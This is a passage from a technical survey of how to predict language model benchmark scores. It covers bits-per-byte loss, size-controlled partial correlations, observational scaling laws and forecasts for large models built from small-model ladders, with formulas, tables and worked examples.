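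Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study by Huang and colleagues found a linear relationship because its models covered only a short stretch of a curve. The study's published coding figures are consistent with this. BPC has a correlation of −0.94 with both the average score and its logarithm, so the data fit a line and an exponential about equally well. The two forms diverge when extrapolated below 0.225, the lowest BPC in the table. At 0.20, the fitted line gives a score of about 54% and the fitted exponential gives 69%. At 0.15, the exponential gives more than 100%, which is impossible, so the true curve must flatten before BPC falls that low.

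The direct evidence for the curve is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a typical error of 0.057 for the exponential and 0.115 for the line, but these don't appear to be comparable, because the first seems to be an error in the logarithm of the score and the second an error in the score itself. The researchers also chose the logarithm after trying both forms on the same models. The curve fitted single tasks less well than the combined score. Results for code repair and the database language SQL were scattered, and one multilingual benchmark, McEval, did not follow the curve at all.

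Both studies support using BPC on fresh code to compare code models. The retest also shows that formatting can distort base models' raw benchmark scores so much that a good predictor looks useless.

### Taking computing cost into account

A large model may compress text better than a small one simply because it does more computation for each token. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, proposed a measure that allows for this. It takes the number of bits a model saves by compressing the text and divides it by the logarithm of the computation used:

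$$\text{IC} = \frac{S - \ell + b}{\log_2 F}.$$

Here $S$ is the average size of a token's text in bits before compression, $\ell$ is the model's loss in bits per token, and $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The offset $b$ is constant for each text, and was −24 for the researchers' main mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. Without $b$, information capacity falls steadily as models in a family get larger. The researchers chose $b$ to make information capacity nearly the same across model sizes in a family, so that similarity is partly a result of their choice.

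If information capacity really is constant within a family, one model is enough to predict the loss of another:

$$\ell_{\text{target}} = S + b - (S + b - \ell_{\text{ref}})\,\frac{\log_2 F_{\text{target}}}{\log_2 F_{\text{ref}}}.$$

On English PDF documents, this predicted losses in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to within 3%. On educational web pages, errors for Qwen2.5 ranged from −6% to 8%, while an older power law, in which loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.076, was sometimes more than 25% off.

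The advantage does not hold on the mixed text, where Qwen2.5-0.5B had a loss of 3.648 bits per token. If the 72-billion-parameter version had the same information capacity, its loss would be about 2.18, but the measured loss was 2.507. The power law predicts 2.51. The two models' information capacities differ by only about 4%, but the numerator of the formula is about three times the loss, so that difference becomes an error of about 13% in the predicted loss.

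The formula predicts loss. To relate information capacity to benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues compared models that use 7 to 12 billion parameters per token, taking the highest scores from the developers' reports. Models with higher information capacity on English text tended to do better on MMLU. On code, Gemma 3 12B had an information capacity of 0.04 and scored 25.7 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-8B had 0.22 and scored 57.5.

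Information capacity is poorly suited to ranking models from different developers because it depends mostly on the tokenizer. Its correlation with the average amount of text per token was above 0.98. On the mixed text, that amount varied by 2.59 bits between recent models, while the loss of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters varied by only 0.33 bits. A high information capacity may be a good sign that a model runs efficiently, but BPB measures more directly how well it predicts text.

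### How much of the correlation is size

Larger models usually have lower BPB and higher benchmark scores. Because of this confounding by size, BPB and scores would be correlated across models of different sizes even if BPB did not predict which models of the same size were better. Confounding can produce very high correlations. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe a correlation of 0.989 between BPB and another measure of loss that falls to 0.057 once a confounder is removed.

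A partial correlation tests for the problem. One way to calculate it is to fit a line that predicts each model's score from the logarithm of its size, and another that predicts its BPB from the same thing. Each model then has two residuals, which show how far its score and its BPB are from what its size would suggest. The partial correlation is the correlation between these residuals. If $x$ is BPB, $y$ the score and $z$ the logarithm of size, it can also be calculated from the three ordinary correlations:

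$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the correlation is −0.95 between BPB and score, 0.90 between log size and score, and −0.92 between log size and BPB. Then

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{-0.95 - (-0.92)(0.90)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.8464)(1 - 0.81)}} = \frac{-0.122}{0.171} \approx -0.71.$$

BPB is still informative in this example, but less so than the correlation of −0.95 suggests. Because size is so closely tied to both measures, the partial correlation is very sensitive to small changes in the correlation between BPB and score. If that correlation were −0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be only −0.42, and at about −0.83 it would be zero.

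Huang and colleagues did not report partial correlations, but their tables give the BPC and scores of every model, which is enough to calculate them:

| Score | Correlation with BPC | Partial correlation, controlling for log size |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.88 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | −0.89 | −0.5 |
| TriviaQA | −0.95 | −0.7 |
| Knowledge average | −0.94 | −0.6 |
| Coding average | −0.94 | −0.93 |
| Mathematics average | −0.95 | −0.93 |

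On HellaSwag, almost all of the correlation disappears after controlling for model size, so an evaluator who already knew the models' sizes would have learned little from their BPC. With only 19 models, a partial correlation of −0.2 is compatible with no relation, and the estimate for MMLU is barely distinguishable from zero. More of the correlation remains on TriviaQA, perhaps because recalling facts has more in common with predicting web text.

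The results for coding and mathematics hardly change. Size was a poor guide to coding ability, with a correlation of only about 0.33. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 46.6 and Llama-2-70B averaged 30.4, and BPC correctly ranked the smaller model higher. Among the 19 general-purpose models alone, the partial correlation for coding is still about −0.88, so the result does not come only from separating specialists from generalists. These models probably differed a good deal in how much code they had trained on, which would affect their BPC on code but not their parameter count.

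Xuyang and colleagues give no table of BPC and score for each model, so the same check can't be done for the retest on code. Their models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so size could account for some of the −0.956 correlation. Yuan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing models within a narrow range of sizes.

Controlling for size can also remove too much. If a larger model answers more questions because it has learned to predict text better, part of the effect of size works through BPB, and the partial correlation understates how closely prediction and ability are linked. Controlling for size also doesn't fully account for differences in training, since two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of data. The partial correlation is still useful in practice because it measures how much BPB adds to a parameter count that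 anyone can look up.

### Predicting scores from other scores

An evaluator could forecast a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on a few others instead of from its BPB. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this with 77 base models from 21 families. It applied principal component analysis, which replaces a set of related measurements with a few weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation, to the models' scores on eight common benchmarks. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80%. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

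To predict a new benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the three combinations. Within a model family, the first combination rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, so computation alone is a poor way to compare models from different developers.

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. They used tasks on which scores had seemed to jump suddenly as models got larger, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training computation or model size. Ruan and colleagues published the curves in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 models released since,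 including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still fitted well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to models that existed when the curves were made.

The method needs only scores, so it also works for closed models. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, a set of tasks that take many steps. The predictions were accurate, but the test covered only two models.

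Model size is a confounder here too. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 of the reasoning tasks in BBH. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict. He argues that the first principal component is largely a proxy for size. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several underlying abilities, which determine the scores, with some error at each step.

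Kearns compared the methods by leaving out one task at a time, fitting each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task, and predicting the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The gap to size alone was much larger, so other benchmark scores evidently contain a good deal of information that the parameter count does not.

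Neither study included BPB, so neither shows whether it would have done better or worse. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same models and target benchmarks.

A predictor built on benchmark scores is affected by any contamination in them. If Qwen's GSM8K score is too high because the problems were in its training data, the forecast for other mathematics benchmarks may also be too high, while BPC on new papers would be unaffected. Published scores are also measured inconsistently. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two underlying factors are enough to describe a large public table of scores, but warns that the table mixes different prompts, reasoning settings and benchmark versions. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested two methods of filling in missing scores on a table from the same project.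 One method, kernel ridge regression, did little better than guessing each benchmark's average, even with up to 15 known scores per model.

There is good evidence that a model's scores on several related benchmarks, if reliable, can predict its score on another, especially when comparing models from different families. BPB is more useful when a model is new, when its scores are suspect, or when the evaluator can choose text close to the skill being measured.

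### Closed models

It may not be possible to measure BPB for many of the strongest models, because the measurement requires the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can obtain these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights. A closed model is available only through its developer's interface, and it is unclear whether the interfaces of the leading closed models currently return them.

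Computing BPB requires the probability a model assigns to each token of an existing text, so probabilities for the tokens it generates itself are not enough. A short list of the most likely next tokens is also not enough, because it would often omit the actual token in the hard-to-predict places that contribute most to BPB.

Even full probabilities would usually come from a post-trained model, and post-training changes a model's BPB on ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues could not fairly measure some open models for the same reason. The developers of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token had not released the base versions. Outsiders comparing such models have to rely on benchmark scores or on loss figures that the developers choose to publish.

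## Predicting a larger model's score from small models

A developer can't measure a large model's BPB before training it, so the forecast has to start from the planned number of parameters, the planned amount of training text and the computation that the two require.

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted a power law relating computation directly to smaller models' average log pass rate on HumanEval, then extrapolated to GPT-4 from runs that used about a thousandth of the computation (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a two-step method that later became common. It estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score. In tests on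 existing models, its forecasts of overall benchmark performance were off by 6 points on average across a tenfold increase in computation.

In two-step prediction, developers now usually fit both curves to a series of small models that share the planned model's data mixture and design but differ in size and length of training. They then put the planned model's size and amount of data into the first curve to predict its loss, and put that loss into the second curve to predict its score.

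### From size and data to loss

The usual formula, often called the Chinchilla formula after the model whose developers proposed it, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the cost of having a limited model and the third the cost of having limited data. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 19% and leaves the other two alone.

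Total computation would be a simpler input, but it hides a difference that matters. A small model trained for a very long time and a larger one trained briefly can use the same computation and end with different losses. Developers often choose the small model because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the formula to make this choice visible. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. If $M = D/N$ is the number of tokens per parameter and $\alpha = \beta$, substituting for $N$ and $D$ gives

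$$L(C, M) = E + \left(a M^{\eta} + b M^{-\eta}\right) C^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta = \alpha/2.$$

Training on more tokens per parameter changes the factor in brackets but not the exponent, so at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss above $E$ falls at the same rate as compute increases.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the four constants to five models with 11 to 411 million parameters. The formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although training it took 300 times as much computation as training all five smaller models. The Marin project, which develops open models, went further by publishing its forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before the run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, again with 300 times less computation, according to the model card for marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams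 7Btokens* (2026), one of the Delphi models.

The formula has done worse in other tests. *Skaling* (2026) fitted it to low-compute runs and predicted 112 high-compute ones with an average error of about 2.3%. A different formula reduced the average error to 0.6%. For models trained near the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law fitted to runs at one fixed ratio did slightly better than either formula.

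The small models' losses also contain measurement error, which extrapolation can magnify. Lourie and colleagues work out the effect for the simple case in which $E$ is known, so that the fit is a straight line on logarithmic scales. For $K$ models at evenly spaced positions $j$ on that line, with average position $\bar{j}$, the forecast at position $t$ is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights

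$$w_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(t - \bar{j})(j - \bar{j})}{\sum_i (i - \bar{j})^2}.$$

With five models at positions 1 to 5 and a target at position 10, the largest model has a weight of 1.6, the middle one 0.2 and the smallest −1.2. If the largest model's loss above $E$ is 1% too high, perhaps because of an unlucky random start or poorly chosen training settings, the forecast rises by about 1.6%. The same error in the middle model raises it by only 0.2%. Extra runs to average out noise therefore help most at the two ends of the series.

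### From loss to score

Gadre and colleagues used an exponential for the second step. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, and measured their loss on a common validation set. The average error rate on 17 benchmarks followed

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\, e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a very poor model and $k$ and $\gamma$ set how fast errors disappear as loss falls. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama collection, the two steps together predicted the average error rate to within 0.05% of its true value, from models that used a twentieth of the computation. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the prediction was 3.6% off.

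The 0.05% error on the RedPajama forecast was partly luck. The errors for models trained on the other two collections were 0.14% and 2.94%. The second step also relied heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took about nine-tenths of the computation spent on the fit. Without that model, the RedPajama error rose to 10.64%. The choice of benchmarks also helped keep the error low, because Gadre and colleagues used only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten or more points above chance.

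Single benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average, so an excellent forecast of the average can be useless to a developer who cares about one benchmark. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for RedPajama and by about 80% for the other two collections. Even on ARC-Easy, it was off by 5% to 29%.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out to predict individual benchmarks. They replaced loss on general text with answer BPB, fitted separately for each benchmark, and replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

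$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy of a model that is guessing, $a + b$ is the highest accuracy the curve allows, $L_0$ is the BPB at which the curve is steepest, and $k$ sets how steep it is. Unlike an exponential, which keeps getting steeper as loss falls, a sigmoid can start flat, rise and level off, as accuracy does on a benchmark that is at first too hard and then too easy.

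The ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the computation used for the two targets combined.

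The first step needs only the final loss of each small model, averaged over the last few checkpoints. The second step can also use checkpoints from the middle of training, because they fell on the same curve. Bhagia and colleagues had about 1,400 points as a result. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit reasonable on benchmarks where the small models had barely begun to improve. The table compares forecast and actual accuracy for each benchmark in the answer-text format, and gives the error in the intermediate forecast of answer BPB.

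| Benchmark | 7B: forecast / actual (%) | 13B: forecast / actual (%) | Error in answer BPB (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 / 49.0 | 51.3 / 51.6 | 1.3% / 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 / 81.3 | 85.3 / 83.2 | 0.3% / 1.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2 / 82.0 | 82.1 / 83.0 | 2.0% / 2.7% |
| Social IQa | 58.7 / 59.9 | 59.9 / 61.6 | 4.3% / 3.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 / 72.6 | 77.6 / 74.1 | 11.7% / 18.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 / 49.4 | 44.9 / 48.6 | 1.3% / 0.9% |
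| ARC-Easy | 76.6 / 84.6 | 77.2 / 87.2 | 13.3% / 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 / 61.9 | 52.7 / 63.8 | 7.0% / 9.4% |

Predictions for four benchmarks were within about two points of the actual scores, and the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. The last column helps show which step caused the errors. On OpenBookQA, the BPB forecast was almost exactly right, so the error came from the second step. On both parts of ARC, the first step predicted too high a BPB and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given BPB, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and WinoGrande, where the small models' scores did not rise steadily. Many other benchmarks have the same problem.

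They suggest checking in advance which benchmarks will be hard to predict by measuring how much the loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7B target. But most of the correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had by far the noisiest loss and the largest error. Leaving it out of the published figures reduces the correlation to about 0.33, so the check may identify an extreme case but not help much in ranking the other benchmarks.

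Answer BPB is also not clearly the best intermediate measure. Bhagia and colleagues repeated the forecasts with loss on C4, which is general web text. The error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 2.2% for the smaller target and from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger, and they kept answer BPB because they cared most about MMLU. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, however, C4 loss had the lower error, at 3.0% against 5.9% for the smaller target and 5.4% against 6.1% for the larger. Answer BPB is closer to the task, but it is computed from much less text, and on ARC that seems to have hurt the forecasts more than the closeness helped.

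Using more compute for the ladder usually makes its predictions more accurate. On MMLU, the error for the 7B model was about 12% with a ladder that used 0.1% of the target's compute, and 1.3% with the full ladder, which used 3.2%. Adding larger models improved the predictions more than training the same models for longer.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and wants to forecast its accuracy on a four-option science test. All the numbers here are invented. The developer trains eight small models, which together take about 2% of the computation of the target:

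| Parameters | Training tokens | Answer BPB | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 2 billion | 1.499 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 billion | 20 billion | 1.175 | 25.3 |
| 0.2 billion | 4 billion | 1.302 | 25.1 |
| 0.2 billion | 40 billion | 1.039 | 26.3 |
| 0.4 billion | 8 billion | 1.142 | 25.4 |
| 0.4 billion | 80 billion | 0.928 | 29.6 |
| 0.8 billion | 16 billion | 1.012 | 26.7 |
| 0.8 billion | 160 billion | 0.838 | 37.0 |

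With $N$ and $D$ both in billions, the best fit to the third column is $E = 0.45$, $A = 0.20$, $B = 0.80$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.30$. The forecast BPB of the target is then

$$L = 0.45 + \frac{0.20}{7^{0.3}} + \frac{0.80}{1400^{0.3}} = 0.45 + 0.112 + 0.091 = 0.653.$$

For the second step, the developer fixes $b$ at 0.25, since guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and $a$ at 0.75, so that a perfect model can reach 100%. The accuracies in the table then give $k = 12$ and $L_0 = 0.70$, and the forecast is

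$$\text{Acc} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{12(0.653 - 0.70)}} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1.57} \approx 0.73.$$

The forecast of 73% is nearly twice the best accuracy in the table, and it is sensitive to errors in the predicted BPB. A sigmoid is steepest at $L_0$, where accuracy changes by $ak/4$ for each unit of BPB, or 2.25 points for every 0.01 here. The target model's predicted BPB is close to $L_0$. If its true BPB is 5% higher than forecast, at 0.685, its accuracy will be 66%, seven points lower. The same 5% error would change accuracy by only about 0.2 points for a model with a BPB of 1.14, where accuracy is still close to chance, and by 1.5 points for one at 0.48, where nearly all answers are correct.

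The problem would remain even with an exact BPB forecast, because the small models' results barely determine the shape of the curve. A slightly gentler sigmoid, with $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 0.672$, stays within one point of all eight accuracies in the table. Chance alone produces larger errors on a 1,000-question test, so the developer could not tell the two curves apart. But at a BPB of 0.653, the gentler curve predicts 66% accuracy instead of 73%.

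### When the small models score near zero

Both problems occurred with the Delphi models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the GSM8K score of the largest model, which was trained with $10^{23}$ operations. It scored about 26%, while every model trained with less than $10^{22}$ operations scored 2% or less. They measured BPB on the worked solutions, fitted a power law from computation to BPB, and then fitted a sigmoid from BPB to accuracy. Because the sigmoid was fitted only to smaller Delphi models with scores near zero, it predicted almost zero for the largest model too, and the forecasts missed by 16 to 24 percentage points.

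Marin's solution is to fit the second curve to other developers' models, some of which already score well. When van Adrichem and colleagues did the same, the sigmoid fitted well, but small errors in the BPB forecast caused large errors in the predicted accuracy because the target lay close to the steepest part of the curve. The method also requires models at least as strong as the planned one, so a developer training the strongest model yet cannot use it.

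Their alternative, hinting, makes the benchmark easier until small models can do some of it. One version shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with a share of the words hidden. A third blends the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has the solution in front of it. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help $H$, and extra help has much the same effect as extra computation. A single curve can therefore describe both:

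$$\text{Acc}(C, H) = \max\left(F,\; \ell + \frac{u - \ell}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of training computation, $F$ is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, and $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score to within 3 points using the blended version and only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the target's computation. An ordinary sigmoid from computation to accuracy gave a prediction 13 points too low with the same models, and 12 points too low with models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations. The blended version's accuracy depended on repeated training runs. When there was one run per budget, instead of three for most budgets, its average error across different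 choices of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

Across several model families and three benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The main comparison leaves out cases where every model already scored above zero. An ordinary fit has more usable data in those cases, so hinting's advantage should be smaller on easier benchmarks. Hinting requires a correct worked solution for every problem, and the blended version also requires a suitable stronger model with the same tokenizer.

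### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, all at Apple, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20, which is close to the most efficient use of computation, and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is training computation, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

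The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. For example, if a model scores 40% on a hypothetical benchmark with $\alpha = 0.3$, ten times as much computation roughly halves $-\ln Q$, from 0.92 to 0.46, and raises the score to 63%. Another factor of ten raises it to 79%. A tenth of the original computation gives 16%, and a hundredth gives less than 3%.

The study covers 12 benchmarks and 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs with at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. They excluded small models that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The average error was 2.0 points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6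 on GSM8K, with 1.7 on HumanEval. A more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve did better on half of the benchmarks but slightly worse on average, with an error of 2.5 points.

They then compared direct and two-step forecasts on the same runs. For the two-step forecasts, they first predicted the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which differs from answer BPB only in how it is divided by length, and then converted it to accuracy with a straight line or a sigmoid.

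| Method | Average error on larger models (points) | Typical error on the fitted models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct, with a bend | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-step, straight line | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first. That can't be the whole explanation, because on average the two-step curves also fitted the small models less well, before any extrapolation. A better choice of curve or intermediate measure might reduce the difference. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, using a sigmoid with seven constants, but on average it did slightly worse than their two-step method. The advantage of Krajewski and colleagues' direct fit may come from having only two constants and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

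When the ratio varies, the direct method needs separate terms for size and data, as in the Chinchilla formula but without $E$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Krajewski and colleagues held out their largest runs and those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study, and fitted this formula to the rest. Its predictions for the held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average. Leaving out $E$ assumes that a large enough model would answer every question correctly, which is false for any benchmark with wrong or ambiguous answers in its key, so they also give a version with a lower maximum score.

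### Pass rates on generated answers

When a model has to write out a solution, the choice of loss is less obvious because many different texts can be correct. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to forecast pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. The study used checkpoints of the eight Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

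The first formula uses only computation, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, and the second uses size and data:

$$-\ln P_k = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad -\ln P_k = E_0 + \frac{N_0}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{D_0}{D^{\gamma}}.$$

The third uses $G$, the probability that the model gives to a benchmark's own reference solution, averaged over the problems:

$$-\ln P_k = \xi_0 + K_0\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa}.$$

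All the constants depend on $k$. $G$ averages probabilities, not their logarithms, so it is dominated by the solutions with the highest probability under the model, whereas in answer BPB each solution is weighted by its length.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formulas by predicting the score of the checkpoint that took the most compute to train, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, from checkpoints that took less. The first two formulas gave reliable results on GSM8K only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The third formula's constants were stable even when fit to models with as little as 1/100,000 of the target's compute, but on MATH its exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range.

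These stable constants did not improve the forecasts. All three formulas were about equally accurate, with the reference solutions slightly more accurate for small $k$ and slightly less accurate for large $k$. The third formula also needs the target's value of $G$. To use it before the target exists, a developer would first have to forecast $G$ from small models.

Even the better forecasts were rough. With one attempt per problem, the error in $-\ln P_k$ from the computation formula levelled off at about 10%. At a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size allows predictions from 3.7% to 6.7%. The fitted limits are also hard to take literally. With few attempts, $E_0$ in the first formula was about 2 on GSM8K, which implies that no amount of computation would raise the pass rate above 14%. In the second formula it was 3.87, which implies a limit of about 2%. With more attempts, $E_0$ fell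 to zero, at around 100 attempts in the first formula and 300 in the second, but forecasting did not become easier. With 10,000 attempts, the computation formula gave reliable results only when the fit included models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's computation, instead of a hundredth.

Patel and colleagues used reference solutions to measure more than likelihood. They had models read expert-written solutions and recorded, among other things, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices, giving more weight to informative tokens. They then used these measures to forecast a model's later accuracy from its early checkpoints. Over an 18-fold increase in computation, their forecasts had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or computation alone. This helps decide whether to continue a run that has already started, which is easier than forecasting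 the score of a model of a size nobody has trained.

### Choosing a method

The best evidence for the direct method is that it predicted more accurately than the two-step method on the same models and benchmarks. But that test extrapolated only 6.7 times beyond the fitted runs. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores for models that took about 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest model in their ladder, so their average error of about 4 points is not obviously worse than an error of 2 points over the shorter distance. Two-step prediction has also worked over a similarly short distance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) trained a model that grows from 5 to 7.4 billion parameters during training, using eight times the computation of the largest fitted run. Its loss on benchmark answers and its combined benchmark score both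 matched the predicted curves.

The direct method is the more natural choice when the small models already score well above chance and the target model is within about a factor of ten of their scale. It has few constants to get wrong, and it works on programming tests and written answers without any reference text. However, it cannot use the smallest models, which take the least compute to train, when they score at chance.

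Two-step prediction can use those models, at least for the first step. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because the developer can compare the large run's BPB with the forecast once training is under way. An error in the BPB forecast needs a different remedy from an error in the score when the BPB forecast was right. Two-step prediction is most useful when the developer already has larger models of a similar kind to determine the shape of the second curve. If there are none and the small models score near zero, hinting has the better record so far, although it has been tested on few model families.

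A developer can test any method before relying on it by leaving out the largest of the small models and predicting their scores from the rest. Epoch AI found that its errors grew as it forecast further ahead, so a three-point error across a tenfold gap probably understates the error across a hundredfold gap.

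## Why a lower loss does not always raise the score

A forecast based on small models can correctly predict a larger model's BPB but not its benchmark score, even when all the models share the same training data and tokenizer. For a fixed tokenizer and test text, BPB and loss per token are proportional, and both depend only on the probability the model gives to that text. A benchmark score also depends on the length of the answer, the probability of the other answers, and whether the questions are too hard for the model.

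### Small errors add up in long answers

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose the only acceptable answer is 30 tokens long, and the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If every correct token has probability $p$ once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^{30}$:

| Probability per token | Loss (bits per token) | Chance of a correct 30-token answer |
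|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.322 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 74% |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the loss by 0.17 bits per token and adds four points to the score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.06 bits per token but adds more than 50 points. A plot of scores against model size would therefore stay nearly flat over a wide range of sizes and then jump, even if the loss fell steadily.

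The average loss over a benchmark also leaves out how the loss is spread across questions. On a two-question test, a model with a loss of 5 bits on each correct answer has a 3% chance of getting each question right. A model with losses of 0.1 and 9.9 bits has the same average loss, but it has a 93% chance of getting the first question right, so its expected score is 47%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By that definition, extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the sudden jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their main example. The GPT-3 family's accuracy on longer answers rose abruptly,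 but token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change to correct an answer, improved smoothly.

A smoother metric is easier to forecast, but the forecast may not be very useful. The survey gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is one edit away from the correct one but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem on a word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved with scale at first and then levelled off, and it was poorly correlated with exact match, so even a perfect forecast of edit distance would have been little help in predicting the score.

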